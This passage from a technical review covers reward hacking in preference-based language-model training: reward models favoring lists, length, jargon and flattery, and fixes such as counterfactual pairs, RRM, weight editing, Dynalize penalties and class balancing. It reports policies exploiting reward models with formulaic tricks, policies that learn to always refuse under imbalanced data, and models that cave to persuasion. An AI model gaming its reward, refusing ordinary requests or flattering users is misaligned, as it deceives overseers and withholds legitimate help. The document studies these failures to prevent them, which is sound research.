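| HelpSteer2, existing pairs | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
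| HelpSteer2, model's own pairs | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing pairs | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own pairs | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added two to four points each time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers, the combined method also kept or improved the starting model's accuracy, while SimPO lost nearly 14 points in one setting. These results show that the method works well overall, but not how much of the gain came from avoiding either type of reward hacking, since nobody knows which training labels were accidents.

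### Better answers from less likely chosen responses

However, DPO often improves a model even while the chosen responses lose probability. It raised the length-controlled win rate of all three models that Im and colleagues trained. In the Reddit experiment, DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO after the first epoch, when its chosen responses had already become less likely.

Im and colleagues offer an explanation based on how much DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama's responses. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. A single drop of 10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if no other token changes. When the policy writes its own answer, it can use a different word at that point and continue much as before. Chosen responses often come from another model anyway, and there is little reason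 for the policy to reproduce them word for word.

A falling chosen reward is a weak warning sign on its own. In the Reddit experiment, it accompanied a slight improvement after one epoch and a collapse after four. In Huang and colleagues' DPO run, the POPE score got worse although the chosen reward stayed above zero. N-DPO's gains on tests with known answers suggest that displacement can cause harm that win rates don't measure. Tracking the chosen reward during training makes sense, but a developer who sees it fall should check the policy's responses before adding a penalty.

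### Conservative training followed by online training

Developers often use DPO as a first stage and then continue with online training against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that the closer the DPO stage kept the policy to the reference model, the more the policy exploited the reward model afterwards.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each policy online on GSM8K problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models fitted to UltraFeedback, and the gold reward was the share of correct final answers. They used the known answers only for evaluation, so the experiment concerns exploitation of a learned reward, although the reward models were trained mostly on general conversation and applied to mathematics.

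To measure exploitation, they divided each reward, proxy and gold, by its starting value, then subtracted the scaled gold reward from the scaled proxy reward. They summed this difference over the parts of the run where it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β.

This evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. They also made the KL penalty in the online stage proportional to β, so the three runs differed in both stages and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first stage.

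The measure itself is a bigger problem. The difference was negative most of the time, which means that the gold reward had grown more than the proxy, relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, it reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, and any correct answer later in the run would make the difference hugely negative. Since the total ignores negative values, this division may be why the least conservative policy came out best.

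The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward model's training data. But entropy, which measures that variety, was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the training data. In their appendix, they also derive the reverse of their main theoretical claim, showing that entropy rises with β. The only measurement that supports their account is the disagreement among the three reward models, which was greater at higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 against 1.80.

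The paper recommends keeping β below about 1.08, but developers shouldn't rely on this figure because it comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to three points. The paper's more modest underlying idea, that staying close to a reference model doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, has better support in Rashidinejad and Tian's proofs.

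## Balancing the data that trains the reward model

Neither reward shaping methods such as PAR nor pair selection changes how the reward model ranks responses. To correct the ranking, developers have to change what the reward model learns. Many of its errors come from surface features that happen to be more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

### From counts to a score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models train on. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 pairs with the same share.

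| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has a list | 200 | 262 |
| Chosen response has no list | 138 | 400 |

Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response contains a list, and adds b to the score if it does. In the 600 pairs where both responses have a list or neither does, b cancels. The other 400 pairs give the loss:

loss = −262 · log σ(b) − 138 · log σ(−b)

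The reward model's loss is lowest when σ(b) = 262/400, so b, the extra reward for using a list, is log(262/138), or about 0.64. Training a policy on this reward magnifies the preference. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using a list by exp(6.4), or about 600. If the reference model uses lists in 30% of its responses, the policy will use them in 99.6%, even though the judges preferred them only about two-thirds of the time.

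Developers can balance the counts by deleting 124 of the 262 pairs that a list won, or by adding 124 pairs that a list lost. Either way b becomes log 1, which is zero, and lists no longer earn any reward.

Balancing is riskier with a real reward model, because its scores also depend on content. Suppose the judges ignored formatting, and responses with lists won more often only because their content was better. A reward model that accounts for content quality would then learn b = 0 from the original data. Deleting 124 list wins at random cuts the odds of a list winning by almost half at every level of content, so the same model would instead learn b = −0.64, a penalty for lists created by the balancing. The counts alone don't show whether the judges favored lists or just better content.

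### Deleting pairs

Length is the most familiar of these features. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared four preference datasets and found that chosen responses were on average 13% to 36% longer than rejected ones. A simple remedy is to drop every pair in which the longer response is more than a set number of times as long as the shorter. With a limit of 1.5, this filter keeps a pair with responses of 300 and 240 words but drops one with responses of 300 and 150 words. It also keeps pairs in which the chosen response is 20% longer, so length can still predict the label in the remaining data.

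Deleting every pair that contains a common feature discards much of the data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of theirs when they removed every pair that contained bold text or a list. The table compares the reward model trained on the remaining pairs with one trained on the full dataset. The first two columns show how often each model gave the higher score to the formatted version of an otherwise identical response, so 50% is ideal. The other columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, excluding pairs that formatting could decide.

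| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two-part score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but made the model worse at everything else. The two-part score in the last row kept all the data. It adapts ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality score and a formatting score. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the comparisons. Extra loss terms push the formatting score to correlate with the number of bold words and list items, and push the quality score not to correlate with them. Developers then keep only the quality score. Bold text appears in so few responses that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation unstable.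 Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the extra terms for batches without formatting.

They didn't train a policy on this two-part reward. This omission matters because the length version of ODIN was among the methods that collapsed when Fu and colleagues trained policies with PPO.

Correcting some of a reward model's biases can also leave others unchanged or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested an open reward model before and after another research group retrained it to reduce several known biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

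### How little biased data it takes

To see how much data creates such a bias, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback comparisons with all the bold text and lists removed. They then added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version labelled as the winner.

| Added pairs, as share of base data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
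| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest of these additions was only a few hundred pairs, which was enough because the cleaned base data had no pairs in which only one response was formatted. In the earlier table's terms, the added pairs supplied hundreds of list wins and no losses. The same pairs would probably have much less effect in a dataset with thousands of ordinary pairs that differ in formatting. The bias depends on the balance among the pairs that differ on the feature, so a developer who looks only at the feature's share of the whole dataset can miss a strong bias.

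The bias carried over to policies. With DPO on a fixed set of prompts, the policies used more bold text and lists than the model they started from, and the reward models trained with added pairs generally increased this further. Even the reward model trained on the cleaned data had some effect. Online methods amplified the bias more. After one round on 20,000 prompts, online DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did on 60,000, and the amount kept rising in later rounds. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

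Most of these policies were trained with a reward model whose data had 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs added, or 2.1% in total. Only two runs used less than 1%, so the evidence that less than 1% is enough is stronger for reward models than for policies.

### Counterfactual pairs

Developers can add pairs that break the link between a feature and the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, list-style structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

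They first measured how much existing reward models relied on each feature. A language model rewrote a response to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result again to have less. Both versions had thus been through rewriting and differed mainly in the feature. For 100 such pairs per feature, three people chose the better version and the majority decided. Two measures summarize the results:

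- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

The reward model's skew should match the human rate, which need not be 50%. But the rates can match even when the model and people disagree about individual pairs. If the model prefers the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, their skew is identical, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%.

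Four reward models trained on the Skywork data had an average miscalibration of 39.4%, which rose above 50% for jargon and vagueness. On these pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference. Structure had the lowest miscalibration because people's preference for lists was about as strong as the models'.

To build the corrective data, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response contained the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response unchanged, so that, for example, a good plain answer is preferred to a weak one full of jargon. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

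Average miscalibration fell by 6.9 percentage points, to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The average gap between model and human skew fell by 10.6 points, from about 20.5 to 10.0. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the models didn't favor these features more than people did to begin with. The counts in the first table show how easily this happens. Rewriting the rejected response as a list in all 400 pairs without lists would add 400 list losses, when 124 are enough to balance wins and losses. Lists would then have 262 wins and 538 losses, and b would be −0.72. The method therefore requires measuring human preference first, to decide which features to correct and how many pairs to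 add.

The tests also stop at the reward model. They don't show whether a policy trained on the corrected model would exploit it less.

### Responses to other prompts

Counterfactual rewriting works only for features that developers have thought of. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *RRM*, short for robust reward model, that doesn't require a list of features. It reuses existing responses under the wrong prompts:

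1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, for example a question about income tax.
2. Pick two other prompts at random, say one about pasta and one about chess, and take the chosen and rejected responses to each.
3. Pair both tax responses with each of the four borrowed responses. In all eight pairs, label the tax response as the winner, including when it is the originally rejected one.
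4. Pair the four borrowed responses with one another under the tax question. Label all six pairs as ties, since none of them answers the question.

A well-formatted pasta recipe now loses to a poorly formatted answer about tax. Across the dataset, the borrowed responses contain lists, bold text and confident phrases as often as the prompts' own responses, so none of these features predicts which response wins a new pair. If the reward model could detect only lists, adding all 14 new pairs per prompt would reduce the reward for a list from 0.64 to about 0.04, based on the counts in the first table.

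A real reward model can learn to rank the eight pairs in step 3 by topic, and once it does, they provide no further training signal about lists. Topic can't separate the responses in the step 4 ties, because neither response is on topic. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so any extra reward for a list increases the loss. The ties alone would reduce b to about 0.08.

The method should work less well for features that depend on the prompt. A borrowed response won't agree with the opinion in this user's question, so in the new pairs agreement with the user appears almost only in the winning responses, which could strengthen sycophancy.

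*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five open reward models with a version of this procedure. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on each of three benchmarks in which surface features favor the wrong response. On the hardest, built from Chatbot Arena votes that went against the more polished response, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.6%, so the models still picked the wrong response most of the time.

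### Retraining on exploits that a policy has found

If developers don't know which features to correct, they can train a policy, see what it exploits and add those exploits to the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that acts as a mental health counsellor. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. The gold measure was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor's conversation from 1 to 6.

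An earlier run had produced a list of 20 exploits, such as asking several questions at once or opening with filler. Baldo and colleagues collected replies from training and picked winners that showed none of the exploits and scored in the reward model's top quarter. They paired each winner with a reply that showed at least one exploit and responded to the same conversation. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, half as many as in the original data.

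Retraining raised the reward model's test accuracy from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the retrained model still showed the same pattern as with the original: the MindEval score rose and then declined while the proxy reward kept climbing.

About half of the 15 exploits that Baldo and colleagues list for the new policy closely resemble old ones, although the researchers describe the new set as mostly different. The repeated exploits include stacked questions, restating the patient's words, menus of options and long explanations of why a technique works, so retraining failed to remove some of the behavior it targeted. Other exploits were new, such as one-word replies like "Night." Many of the original exploits involved padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favor brevity too much.

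This is the strongest evidence against relying on data balancing, but it comes from one task and one way of building pairs. The winning replies had to score well under the old reward model, so the new data could pass on errors that nobody had listed. The winning and losing replies also differed in many ways besides the exploit, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites changed little else. A more careful retraining might have done better. Test accuracy would not have shown the difference in either case, because ordinary test comparisons contain few of the responses that a policy produces under optimization.

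### Penalties updated during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of listed exploits in the response)

The list of penalties starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws that the higher-scoring responses share and can write a new penalty for one of them if the flaw appears under at least two prompts. A second pass rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model then checks every new response against the whole list. A penalty that no longer applies to any sampled response leaves the list but can return later.

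Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks several questions at once, while another scores 1.1 and does neither. The penalties for these two faults lower the first reply's score to 0.4, so training now favors the second.

The table shows gold scores over 200 training steps. The second task was writing short stories. It used an open reward model trained on human preferences and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

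| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread the same way until a penalty covered it, and then declined. This illustrates the method's main limitation, which Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. It can't respond to an exploit until the policy is using it. The method also requires an extra model call for every training response.

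GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results, so the scores could reflect its own biases. Two other judge models rated the same counselling conversations, and their scores showed an even larger advantage for the penalties at step 200. The biggest gain by far was on MindEval's rating for natural, unformulaic language, at 1.14 points, compared with 0.19 for clinical accuracy. The method mainly stopped the replies from becoming formulaic, which is close to what the penalties describe. Baldo and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed list of penalties applied from the start, so it's unclear how much updating the penalties contributes.

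Penalties also helped with the retrained reward model and in training on whole conversations, so developers can combine the two approaches.

### Editing the reward model directly

Another option is to change the reward model's weights without training. A reward model's last layer multiplies its internal state h, a long list of numbers, by a fixed vector w:

r = w · h

If some direction in h corresponds to an exploited feature, developers can remove that direction from w. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, find such directions from pairs of good responses and flawed ones with similar length and structure. They keep only the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed response, subtract the good response's internal state from the flawed one's, and average the differences. They do this for the three or four types of flaw on which the model performs worst. With P for the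 projection onto the resulting directions, the edit is:

w_new = w − α · P · w

Suppose w = (2, 1) and the first coordinate represents the flaw. With α = 1 the new vector is (0, 1), so the flaw no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25 it is (−0.5, 1), so the flaw lowers the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edit reversed the reward along the flaw directions instead of just removing it.

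Editing was compared with fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs mixed with three or five times as many ordinary comparisons. On the targeted flaws, editing raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 points over fine-tuning on the better of the two mixtures. Liu, Bo and colleagues also report improvement on the untargeted flaws for all eight models, but their results show small declines for three of them.

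The fine-tuning baseline was weak. The benchmark's training split has only about 160 flawed responses, and on some models fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than two points. Bharadwaj et al. and Baldo et al. used far more data. The results show that editing makes better use of a few examples, which is useful when a developer has just discovered an exploit, but not that it beats fine-tuning on a large, well-built dataset.

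BiasReducer extends the idea to a set of reusable edits for features such as length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy. For each feature, it estimates a direction from existing preference data and picks the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the edits by how strongly the scores depend on each feature and how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking requires no preference labels for the new responses.

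The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five reward models. "Mixed data" means fine-tuning on both ordinary comparisons and rewritten pairs that change one feature.

| Benchmark | Mixed data | RRM procedure | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | +2.0 | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +4.2 | +4.8 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | +3.5 | +4.6 | +6.9 |

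The advantage isn't uniform. On JudgeBiasBench, the RRM procedure did better than BiasReducer on two of the five models. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edited models reached 50.8% on average, which is no better than guessing.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also used GRPO to train policies on one of the reward models before and after editing, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses. Both policies gave shorter and less sycophantic responses when trained on the edited reward model. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for Qwen3-4B and was practically unchanged for Llama 3.2 3B, at 4.01 against 4.02. They used the reward model that editing had improved most on Arena-StyleConflict. They didn't compare these policies with ones trained on the fine-tuned reward models, so it remains open whether editing leads to better policies than data balancing.

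### Predicting what the policy will do next

A correction to one feature can change others through the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, propose a way to estimate this in advance. They sample responses from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. The predicted change in a feature is then:

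change in feature ≈ κ · covariance(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is computed among responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The constant κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. If a prompt's longer responses gain more reward from the edit than its shorter ones, the formula predicts that responses will become longer, even if the edit was meant to change only the reward for headers.

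Wang, Zhang and colleagues built eight reward models with controlled changes to the rewards for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and trained small policies on each. Two of the reward models combined a higher reward for summaries with a lower one for headers, and their policies' responses grew so long that 30% and 48% reached the maximum length. For the other six, the formula explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

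Predicting exploitation was harder. They replaced the feature in the formula with the gap between proxy and gold reward, to predict which edits would reduce that gap. The predicted ranking closely matched the actual one over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of the controlled edits had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. A short trial run can therefore favor a correction that does worse in full training, and developers may need to repeat the forecast with fresh samples as the policy changes.

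## Balancing the classes in the policy's training data

When most training prompts call for the same behaviour, a policy can learn to produce that behaviour for every prompt, even if its reward has no errors to exploit.

### When one behaviour is usually right

Suppose every training prompt calls for either a refusal or an answer, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for the right kind of response and 0 for the wrong kind. A policy that always refuses earns an average reward equal to the share of prompts that call for a refusal. A policy that recognizes each class 75% of the time averages 0.75, whatever the mix of classes.

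| Share of prompts to refuse | Always refuses | Right on 75% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A policy that tells the classes apart gets more reward than one that always chooses the larger class only once its accuracy exceeds that class's share of the data. With a 90/10 split, a policy that improves from 60% to 85% accuracy still gets less reward than one that ignores the prompt and always chooses the larger class.

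The policy can't get around this by relying on cues in the prompt. Suppose a cue appears in 75% of harmless prompts and 25% of harmful ones. In a set of 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, it appears in 225 harmful and 75 harmless ones. Only a quarter of the prompts with the cue are harmless, so refusing them all still earns more reward than answering them. With 500 prompts of each kind, the cue appears in 125 harmful and 375 harmless ones, and answering earns more.

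Balancing usually makes sense because most users ask harmless questions, unlike the 90/10 mix in the training data, and developers may care more about one kind of mistake than the other. If users did send that mix and every mistake were equally harmful, always refusing would be better than a policy that is right 75% of the time. Giving a larger reward for the right response to the rarer class has a similar effect to balancing.

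A policy that has already settled on one behaviour is also hard to retrain. If it refuses 99% of the time, a group of eight responses sampled for a harmless prompt will be all refusals in 92% of cases. All eight then score zero, so GRPO gets no gradient from that prompt. Adding harmless prompts at this stage therefore helps slowly, and it's better to balance the data from the start.

### How a policy gets stuck

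In the example above, always refusing earned more reward than a policy that couldn't yet tell the classes apart well. But imbalance can also trap a policy that could earn more by taking the prompt into account. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small mathematical model. The paper is mainly about training agents that learn from a series of related tasks, which requires a policy to act on what it has found out about its surroundings instead of on habit.

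The model has two contexts and two actions. A context is a pair of numbers, and each action pays the number in its position:

| | Numbers the policy sees | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Context 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The reward is exact, with no reward model to introduce error. If context 1 comes up 80% of the time, always choosing action 1 earns an average reward of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for choosing the right action in each context.

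With z₁ and z₂ for the two numbers, the policy is:

log-odds of action 1 = w₁ · z₁ − w₂ · z₂ + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ let the policy respond to the context, while b favors one action in both contexts. All three start at zero, so the policy initially chooses at random. Chen and colleagues train it with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to its reward.

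At the start of training with an 80/20 mix, the log-odds of action 1 rise at a rate of 0.076 in context 1, where it is right, and 0.074 in context 2, where it is wrong. The policy learns almost nothing except a general preference for action 1. This happens because the two contexts look so similar that an update raising the log-odds of the right action by 1 in one context lowers the log-odds of the right action by 0.98 in the other. With a 50/50 mix, these effects mostly cancel, leaving only the small part that depends on the context. The log-odds of the right action then rise slowly in both contexts, at a rate of 0.001.

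The general preference for action 1 then shrinks the gradient that would correct it. The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of action 1. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.001 at p = 99.9%, because the policy rarely samples action 2 and so rarely receives its higher reward in context 2.

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually learns the right action in both contexts, as long as both occur and the weights can grow without limit. But this can take extremely long. In their simulation at 80/20, the policy still preferred action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates. By their equations, the probability of the right action in context 2 is then below 0.1%, and the policy would need trillions more updates to recover.

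They then added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and trained 11 policies on mixes from 0/100 to 100/0. The policy trained at 50/50 chose the right action about 93% of the time in both contexts, and those trained at 60/40 or 40/60 were nearly as good across all test mixes. Policies trained at 70/30 or beyond strongly favored the common action in both contexts. When tested on a 70/30 mix, the policy trained on that mix earned only about 0.54, while the policy trained at 50/50 would have earned 0.59.

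The switch between 60/40 and 70/30 depends on the details of this model, especially the similarity of the two contexts, so it is weak evidence of where the limit lies for a language model. A language model can easily distinguish a request for a cake recipe from one for a bomb recipe, so learning to answer the first should interfere less with refusing the second. The two-context model is more relevant to prompts near the boundary, where a harmless and a harmful request share most of their words.

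### Resisting and accepting persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) is the most direct test of class balance in preference-based fine-tuning. The policy should keep a correct answer when a user disputes it and change a wrong answer when a user corrects it. A policy trained only on the first kind of case can succeed by never changing its answer.

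The preference pairs came from conversations between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, about trivia questions with known answers. Both models first answered on their own, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. They then took turns trying to persuade each other. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, each under a different instruction. A persuading model was told to argue from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a responding model was told to be stubborn or agreeable. The replies formed a tree of conversations up to four turns deep, and a branch ended as soon as the models agreed.

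Each reply received a score:

score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + sum of the scores of the replies that follow it

Suppose one model has said that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and another argues for Sydney. If the first model insists on Canberra, its reply scores 1, and if two of the three possible responses to that reply then concede, the total is 3. If the first model switches to Sydney, its reply scores 0 and the branch ends. These two replies form a training pair, with the one that insists on Canberra as the chosen response.

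Taken literally, the rule can favor the wrong reply when the model should accept a correction. If the model has said Sydney and the other model argues for Canberra, accepting the correction scores 1 and ends the branch. Insisting on Sydney scores 0, but the conversation continues, and every later reply that names Canberra adds a point. Two such replies would give this branch the higher total and make the reply insisting on Sydney the chosen one. Averaging the scores in each branch instead of adding them would avoid this.

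Pairs that taught resistance outnumbered pairs that taught acceptance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the resistance pairs to make the numbers equal. They also trained one policy only on resistance pairs and another only on acceptance pairs, matching the amount of data to the smaller set. All the policies went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then DPO. They therefore learned from an implicit reward, with preference labels based on known answers instead of a judge's preferences.

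In half of the test cases, the policy had to keep a correct answer, and in the other half it had to give up a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

| Model | Training pairs | Keeps a correct answer | Gives up a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| | Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
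| | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| | Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

On the two smaller models, training only on resisting pairs roughly doubled resistance but reduced acceptance by about two-thirds, and overall accuracy fell. Training on both resisting and accepting pairs raised overall accuracy by 11 to 18 points on every model.

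On the 70B model, the policy trained on both kinds was also far better at resisting than the one trained only to resist. The chosen reply in a resisting pair always disagrees, so a policy trained only on these pairs can lower the loss by always disagreeing, whichever answer is correct. When disagreeing is the wrong choice in half the pairs, the policy has to compare the answers. Part of the gap may also come from how checkpoints were selected. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose checkpoints for the policies trained on one kind using validation data of that same kind, which would not have revealed that a policy resisted too often.

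Training on accepting pairs alone had little effect. It slightly lowered acceptance in both small models and raised it by five points in the largest. The untrained models already accepted readily, so these pairs had little room to increase acceptance.

A second test shows how far a one-sided policy can degenerate. The policies answered 1,000 trivia questions and were then challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The table gives the 70B policies' accuracy before and after this challenge.

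| Training pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The policy trained only to resist lost almost no accuracy under challenge, but its accuracy was lower to begin with. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer the questions, and its accuracy before the challenge varied by about 28 points (one standard deviation) between runs. The 70B policy trained on both kinds of examples kept its accuracy and stopped backing down. For the smaller policies, training on both kinds lowered accuracy before the challenge, from 61.6% to 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.5% to 50.0% for Mistral 7B, but both were still much more accurate after the challenge than their untrained versions.

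Stengel-Eskin and colleagues checked what the balanced 8B policy relied on when it changed its answer. They fitted a logistic regression to predict its decisions from six features, including how confident each speaker sounded and whether the new answer was correct. Only two features mattered, the probabilities the policy gave to its original answer and to the proposed one, and together they predicted its decision 96% of the time. An opponent's confident tone had no significant effect. The policy had learned to compare the two answers, which is close to the target behaviour.

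Balanced training also helped in discussions without scripted persuasion. When the untrained 70B model discussed questions with the 8B model, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. Switching the order changed accuracy by 82% of the difference between the two models' accuracies when they worked alone. After balanced training of the larger model, the figure was 18%.

### Judging correct and incorrect solutions

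Class balance can shift during training when the policy produces part of its own training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained policies to solve mathematics problems and to judge solutions. Each policy wrote several solutions to each problem. It then wrote several critiques of some of these solutions, each ending in a verdict of right or wrong. A rule compared every solution with the known answer, and a correct solution received a reward of 1. A critique received 0.7 if its verdict matched the rule's.

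Early in training, only about 10% of the solutions by the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, were correct. A policy that called every solution wrong would therefore have received an average reward of 0.63 per critique, while one that judged both correct and wrong solutions accurately 75% of the time would have received 0.525.

Yang and colleagues derive how this affects a policy that is already somewhere in between. Let q be the share of correct solutions, P₁ the probability that the policy recognizes a correct solution, and P₂ the probability that it recognizes a wrong one. Then:

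average reward = 0.7 · [q · P₁ + (1 − q) · P₂]

They assume that over a few training steps the policy trades one kind of accuracy for the other, so that P₁ + P₂ stays at some constant S. Substituting S − P₁ for P₂ gives:

average reward = 0.7 · [(2q − 1) · P₁ + (1 − q) · S]

When q is below one half, the factor 2q − 1 is negative, and the policy gains by recognizing fewer correct solutions. At q = 0.1, trading ten points of P₁ for ten points of P₂ raises the average reward by 0.056. Late in training, when about 45% of solutions were correct, the same trade raised it by only 0.007. The incentive to make this trade is therefore strongest at the beginning of training, when the policy is also worst at judging.

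Assuming a constant S fits a policy that only becomes more likely to call a solution wrong. It leaves out real improvement, which raises P₁ and P₂ together and increases the reward at any q. The derivation therefore shows which way the imbalance pushes the policy, but not whether real improvement will outweigh that effect.

They fix this by filtering the critique data. If the solutions to a problem are all correct or all wrong, the filter leaves them out. Otherwise, it keeps one correct and one wrong solution, picked at random. This sets q to one half, so the first term disappears. Both solutions answer the same problem, so the policy also can't judge them by how hard the problem looks.

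The filter discards many problems. Yang and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem. If each solution had an independent 10% chance of being correct, 59% of problems would have no correct solution and would be dropped. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the share would be higher at the same average accuracy. The dropped problems also tend to be the hardest, so the policy gets no practice in spotting mistakes on them.

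Training on both solutions and filtered critiques gave an average accuracy of 59.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for training on solutions alone.

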